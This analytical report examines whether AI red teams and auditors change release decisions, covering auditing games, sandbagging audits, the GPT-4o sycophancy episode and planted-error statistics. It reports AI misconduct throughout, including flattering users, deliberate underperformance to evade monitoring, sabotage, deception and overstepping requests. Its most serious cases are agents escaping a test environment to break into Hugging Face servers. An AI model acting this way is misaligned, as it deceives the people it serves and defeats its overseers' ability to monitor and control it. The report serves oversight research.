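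A red team is an appointed critic, so Nemeth's results are discouraging for AI developers. But a red team can offer evidence as well as arguments. If it produces a transcript in which a model lies to its user, the developer can repeat the test, so the tester's sincerity doesn't matter. Sincerity probably matters more when people agree about what the model did but disagree about whether it is serious enough to delay a release. The groups in the experiments also lost nothing by abandoning their first idea, whereas a developer may lose months of work and a lead over its competitors.

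### Searching for a fault that someone put there

Researchers use *auditing games* to measure how often red teams find faults. One team trains a fault into a model, and other people investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a prominent early game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to seek high scores from the systems that rate AI answers, even when this made its answers worse for users. For example, it recommended bottled water too often.

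Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The fourth team also consisted of different people, so its failure alone does not prove that access made the difference.

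Later work supports that explanation, however. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the same game many times, which people cannot do once they know the answer. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers had used this game while developing them. Another agent, built to search broadly for bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

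These games included no sound models, so an auditor could not wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include some. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make an auditor suspect them.

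A team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three sound models. They then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, which usually brings out a hidden ability. This helped them identify the second sandbagger, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model without examining any.

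This was one team and five models, so it does not establish a general failure rate. The red team also designed the models to fool the auditors, and accidental faults may be easier to detect. But a developer that receives many false accusations from a red team has good reason to discount its reports, and may then act on a smaller share of the true ones.

### Evidence that gets lost before the decision

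In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two models that were not saboteurs. An AI agent first held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

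Bowman judged all five correctly and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs. But the AI agent's overall summary and scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. A manager who saw only the summary would have had no particular reason to stop the other two saboteurs.

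The agent's job was harder than in a real audit because even the sound models misbehaved more than the ones Anthropic releases. Compared with a normal model, all three saboteurs would have been identifiable from their scores alone. But the job was also easier in one way, because a saboteur in a real audit might know about the audit and behave well until it was over. Bowman also risked nothing by promising to block a release, since no release was going to happen.

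A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had a similar problem with unused evidence. Its targets were 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only converse with the target, and 58.0% of the time with the best of the extra tools. Some tools revealed useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, which used them too little, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

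| Auditing game | Who searched | Faults found | Sound models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | No sound models |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, same game | AI agents | 13% singly, 42% pooled | No sound models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
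| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | 35.5%, or 58.0% with the best tool | No sound models |

Success evidently depends on the kind of fault and how it got into the model. In AuditBench, the best tool raised the agent's success rate above 80% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was much less helpful with models that had learned from examples, and hardly helped when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these models would resemble one with a naturally occurring fault, so a developer cannot take any figure in the table as its own red team's success rate.

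### What developers did with the warnings

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". It saw by April 27 that something was wrong and started restoring the old version on April 28.

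The testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. Its managers therefore had only the testers' vague unease, not a specific warning, to weigh against several favourable measurements.

One of those measurements, whether users liked the update, was poor evidence. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the update, which it believes may have encouraged the flattery. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test, so the users' approval was not an independent reason to trust the update.

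Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the testers' unease among the signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely, but that sign is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not report how the testers had felt about the others. Managers should have given the testers' unease much more weight if it was unique to this update than if the testers felt the same way about most updates, including harmless ones.

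OpenAI responded by changing its rules. It had used its tests for deception and hallucination, in which a model makes things up, mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a release. The company said it would now treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, gave a much clearer warning when it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic continued to work on the model and released a later version in May 2025. This does not clearly show that outside scrutiny overturned a decision, because Apollo had tested an unfinished model. Anthropic's own researchers were also auditing Opus 4, and the company might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice.

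An accident in July 2026 had a more visible effect than any known red-team report. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused some of its training, including some for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks to improve its security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work and had found that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

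OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite some unfavourable test results. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI had found the model's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, the model sometimes did so by deliberately underperforming. But OpenAI had also tightened its precautions. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does inside the company, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. A count of cancelled releases would miss changes like these.

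Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The cancellation was probably a significant loss for OpenAI, because people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

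This is the clearest of these cases because the company dropped a planned release after its testers found a fault, but outsiders cannot confirm that the decision was right. If a developer wrongly releases a model, users may discover the mistake within days, as they did with GPT-4o, but nobody finds out if it wrongly shelves one, because the model never goes into use. Public evidence will therefore reveal more of the mistakes developers make by ignoring a red team than of those they make by listening to one.

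### Why nobody can calculate the rate

The handful of known cases cannot show how often red teams change decisions, because nobody publishes the total number of cases. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need to know how many models and updates red teams examined, how many serious faults they reported, and what the developer did about each one.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. The public learned about GPT-4o because users could see the fault. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after a newspaper reported it. The public would rarely hear about a fault that engineers fix during training, or about an objection that managers dismiss if no harm follows.

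This could badly skew a count of public cases. Suppose a developer's red teams raise 40 serious concerns in a year, and 30 of them lead to a change of plan. The public hears about 2 of those 30, and about 4 of the 10 that managers dismissed, because users noticed the harm. Someone who counted the public cases would conclude that the developer acts on a third of its red teams' concerns, when it acts on three-quarters. If the developer instead publicised the releases it had cancelled, and nobody noticed the faults it had ignored, the count would overstate how often it acts.

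A developer's private records might not settle the question either. If a red team reports fifty faults in one model and only one stops the release, the rate is 2% when counted by findings and 100% when counted by releases. The developer also has to know what it would have done without the report, which is difficult unless someone recorded the plan before the red team began.

Red teams should not necessarily change every decision, because they search for the worst behaviour they can find. Discussing its own audits, Anthropic advises caution about estimates of how often such failures occur, because the audits deliberately look for interesting failures and the test situations often contain details tailored to a particular model. A fault that appears in half of these tests might almost never appear in ordinary use. But a model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it detects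 that it is being tested, so developers cannot assume that red teams always exaggerate the danger.

### Independence and access

Most of the people who test a model before its release work for the company that made it. English judges were less willing to reverse colleagues they were about to hear cases with, and an internal red team always works alongside the people it criticises. The company also loses money when a release is late. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, as expected, when they disagreed about whether to slow down.

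People who do this work may put their jobs at risk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain in detail what the researchers had done.

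The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the independent non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that people can still monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

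The public evidence does not establish which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect confidential information, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an outside investigation. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about them had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues may say less to evaluators if they now believe that speaking frankly could get them fired, even if OpenAI never intended that.

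Outside evaluators have less to fear from a developer's managers, but they usually depend on the developer for access. In Marks and colleagues' game, the one team that failed could only converse with the model. A developer could invite independent evaluators, give them too little access to find anything, and truthfully announce that they found no serious fault. An internal team can examine the model much more thoroughly but has more to lose by objecting to its release.

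The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. Such monitors could have an insider's access without being OpenAI's employees. Their independence would depend on whether OpenAI could remove them, limit what they saw or stop them from publishing. Unless they could also block a release, they could only advise OpenAI, as Apollo could only advise Anthropic.

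## How can an overseer tell whether scrutiny is working?

When a red team finds nothing wrong with a model, the developer cannot tell whether the model is sound or the team missed something. Some crime laboratories and airports deal with this by slipping known errors into their staff's ordinary work. They do it year-round, so their experience is more useful to an AI overseer than the one-off trials at medical journals.

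### Fake evidence and fake bombs

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began planting test samples in 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, disguises them as real cases. For a drink-driving test, it buys blood with a known alcohol level, puts it in a police evidence kit, invents a suspect and submits the kit under the name of an officer who has agreed to take part.

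Analysts sometimes recognize a blind test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the handwriting on some forms was too neat, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One analyst spotted a fake because "no one holds a crowbar like this". Analysts who correctly report a test win a $10 gift card, and those who are wrong owe the director a dollar, so the laboratory learns how often its tests are recognized.

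*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 planted samples from 2015 to 2018 and recognised 51 of them as planted. They got the expected result on all 317 blood-alcohol samples completed by July 2018 and all 141 fingerprint samples completed by the end of 2018.

The firearms results are harder to interpret. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no unsatisfactory results in 51 planted cases, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. That may be the right response to a badly damaged bullet, but a reviewer who cannot tell whether something is wrong has not caught the error. An overseer should count inconclusive answers separately.

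Airports use software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

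Screeners who found more of the fake images also found more of the real items in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fake ones, so the image scores overstated their performance. The gap may be because some of the images look artificial or become familiar.

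Planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are better, but not how good any of them are. An AI developer could use many easily made planted errors to compare reviewers, and a smaller set of real mistakes that users discovered later to estimate the actual catch rate. It would also need to include sound work to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. The airport study could not measure this, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons such as oversized bottles.

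### How many planted errors are enough?

If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they miss none of *n* planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 planted errors, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If reviewers catch all 300 planted errors, that supports a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because reviewers who miss 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. When there are no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so a perfect score on 30 supports only a miss rate below about 10%. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

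Houston's director reported limits of this kind in 2017, after 189 planted toxicology samples. The laboratory could establish that its error rate was below 3% on positive samples but could only establish a limit of 9% on negative ones, because it had tested fewer negative samples.

Such numbers take time to collect. The Houston Forensic Science Center's papers for its May *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) set monthly targets of 12 planted samples in toxicology and one in firearms. At that pace, 300 samples would take about two years in toxicology and 25 years in firearms. An AI developer can plant errors much faster, but 300 versions of the same mistake would show little about how well reviewers catch other kinds.

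Planted errors can also end up in real records. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) considered a case in which the Houston laboratory had accidentally uploaded two planted DNA profiles to CODIS, the national DNA database, and took no further action. On another occasion, an analyst found methamphetamine in a planted sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, and the quality division had probably contaminated the sample. A developer that plants faults in computer code needs a reliable way to remove them, and should recheck its answer key when a good reviewer disagrees with it.

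Reviewers who recognise a test may also work harder on it. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as casework than on declared tests. An AI critic or judge might recognise a planted error too, and offering a gift card for reporting tests would not help if the model concealed that it had recognised one. The developer could ask a second model to sort planted errors from real ones. If it can, the reviewer probably can too. Failure is only weak reassurance, because the reviewer may notice clues that the second model missed.

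### When two reviewers miss the same error

Adding a second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses and the second one catches. If each misses a share *m* of errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, both miss 4% when their misses are independent and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, the second reviewer catches only 8 of every 20 errors the first misses, instead of 16.

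The correlation also undermines capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors remain. If each reviewer finds 80 of 100 errors and the correlation is 0.5, 72 errors are on both lists. The method then estimates a total of 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89 errors. The reviewers have found 88 between them, so only about one seems to remain, when 12 do. With planted errors, the overseer can count how many both reviewers missed.

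AI models' mistakes overlap considerably. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For *k* judges, the equivalent number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which makes these nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges a developer added, they would never be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to do this less than once. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the supposed errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

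A panel of AI models sometimes does better than its best member and sometimes worse. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote often missed the right answer.

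Choosing reviewers from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims. They read the models' judgments from internal activity and found an error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within them), and with another way of reading the judgments it was slightly higher. The reviewers' error rates matter at least as much as the correlation, so a second reviewer that is different but less accurate may add little.

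Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. Low confidence is not a reliable warning of these errors either. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some high-confidence mistakes.

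An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The overseer can then prove a shared error rate of at least 6%, although the real rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the overseer can't distinguish this from both being right. The check is therefore least useful for models that have learned never to contradict themselves.

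### What to record and what it costs

An overseer can learn more from ordinary reviews by asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the model's. In the Houston laboratory's blind verification, which is similar, the two examiners compare conclusions only after both have finished. The best evidence for this practice comes from the European firearms casework, where hiding the first answer made the odds of disagreement five times higher.

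Recording a judgment first does not stop people from deferring afterwards. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers gave their own estimates before seeing them, and still ended up no more accurate than the model. But the overseer can measure the deference, because the record shows what each person would have decided alone. The method is slow, because the reviewer has to work through the question from the beginning. Houston aims for only three blind verifications a month, and an AI overseer could likewise use a random sample. The method fails when the reviewer cannot form an opinion on a hard question without the model.

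An overseer who records the judgments before and after scrutiny can count both the wrong answers that were corrected and the right answers that were abandoned. Counting only corrections can mislead. People who questioned a single AI consultant abandoned about as many right answers as wrong ones, so their corrections alone would have made the questioning look more helpful than it was. Keeping this log takes little work, but someone has to know the right answers to at least some of the questions. Recording the judges' initial confidence is also useful. Carro and colleagues found that judges who started out less confident gained more from debate, so an overseer with a limited budget could hold debates mainly on cases where confidence is low.

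Neither log covers the answers that nobody challenged. To estimate how many of those are wrong, the overseer has to audit some at random. Suppose reviewers have corrected 100 wrong answers, and 10,000 others went unchallenged. An auditor checks 300 of the 10,000 and finds 6 mistakes, or 2%, which suggests that about 200 of the unchallenged answers are wrong. Ignoring any mistakes that survived a challenge, reviewers caught 100 of about 300 wrong answers, or one third. The audit sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 60%.

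Baseball's cameras check unchallenged pitches automatically, but an AI auditor must check much more carefully than the original reviewer did, so each audit takes a lot of work. The Houston laboratory also monitors its analysts' testimony in court, so it does not depend on defence lawyers to notice a problem. It monitored 85% of testimonies in the first four months of 2026.

Finally, a developer can publish how many models its red teams examined, how many serious objections they raised and how many led to a change. Houston publishes its monthly targets for planted samples and the number it submitted, so outsiders can see whether the programme is still running. The case for publishing these counts rests more on arithmetic than on experiments, because nobody can calculate a rate without a total. Counts need not reveal confidential details. A team may inflate them with trivial objections to look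 busy, so the developer should define in advance what makes an objection serious.

### Comparing oversight methods

Developers also need to know which oversight method to use. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose comparing methods by how much better an AI system does when it tells the truth. Suppose a judge gives a true answer a probability of 80% when an AI argues for it, and a false answer 60% when an AI argues for that instead. The *agent score difference* is

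log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29

A judge who believes everything gives both answers 100%, so the difference is zero. That judge could still be very accurate. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which side to argue on school maths questions, it argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often. An overseer who measured only accuracy would therefore rate blind trust as an excellent oversight method.

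A small demonstration compared several methods on 100 maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to answer alone, apparently because the consultant had more chances to mislead the judge when they talked. Adding turns to the debates made no significant difference.

The researchers had told the models to lie, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do it better. The judge and debaters are also much less capable than current models. A developer would have to repeat the comparison with its own systems, and could at the same time check that the critic knows more than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's objections.

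### How many human judgments does a debate need?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask how much work debate leaves for the human judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information, that the judge must read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation. Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits is at most

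log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads only about 20 bits to identify the step Bob chose and three more for its result and two inputs. But the proof assumes that Bob can always find the wrong step.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't know which, but if he picks at random from the papers she is relying on, he has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of picking one she misdescribed. Eleven picks would give him about a 96% chance of catching her.

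If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses. Like the earlier prover-estimator debate, the method works only for arguments that still hold when they contain some mistakes. But its guarantee is stronger, because honesty is the best strategy on each question, not just on average.

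The number of judgments grows quickly when the papers' own claims need breaking down too. If Alice splits each claim into 99 smaller ones in three successive rounds, she ends up with about 970,000 final claims. Bob's chance of reaching a false one in a single debate may be as low as 1 in 64 (¼ × ¼ × ¼), so the debate has to run about 190 times to give him a 95% chance of reaching one at least once. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which means it uses people's answers but no information about how they reach them.

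A total of 190 judgments is far fewer than 970,000, but the judge must be extremely reliable. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, the chance of at least one false alarm in 190 debates is about 85%. An honest Alice would then usually lose unless someone rechecked each alarm before acting on it. The proof avoids this problem by assuming the judge is always right.

### What a safety case needs from judges

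Buhl and colleagues show that a safety argument based on debate would depend heavily on the judges. They sketch a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The safety case has four main claims.

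1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
3. The agent stays about as honest in use, because the developers keep training it through debate.
4. The few wrong answers that remain cannot cause a disaster.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and at most 1% are bad, it can take about 10 bad ones. The argument works if sabotage would require 100, but not if it would require only five. It therefore does not cover systems that could do great harm with a single action.

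Judges matter most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues, like Voudouris and colleagues, worry about a judge's systematic mistakes rather than random ones. People cannot judge every debate, so an AI model would imitate their judgment, and it would have to do so accurately.

The developers would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of passing a false paper, the paper would pass all five debates only 0.03% of the time. But if the judge tends to miss that kind of falsehood, the debates aren't independent, and repeating them may not help.

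| What the safety case needs | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| People make few systematic mistakes on the small questions that settle a debate | Partly. People have judged whole debates, and biased arguments often misled them |
| An AI judge accurately imitates people | Partly. On the same debates, AI judges and people changed their minds at different rates |
| Training rewards debaters for correct answers | Partly. Training improved accuracy in maths, but the critics learned to bluff |
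| Debaters do not deliberately avoid good arguments during training | No. Buhl and colleagues knew of no robust way to ensure this |
| Small errors do not change a debate's conclusion | No. The proofs assume it, and Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to show it |

Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. The newer protocol from Li and colleagues strengthens the theory behind the second claim but does not address judges' mistakes. Planted errors would be most useful here if they targeted the judges' suspected weaknesses.

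*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers have tended to treat a safety case for alignment as a justification written after development. In industries with a long record of managing dangerous systems, engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues' plan includes continued training while the agent is in use, but the developer would also have to keep testing the judges. It could keep planting errors in the debates they see, and stop using the agent if the judges caught a smaller share of those errors than the safety case had assumed.
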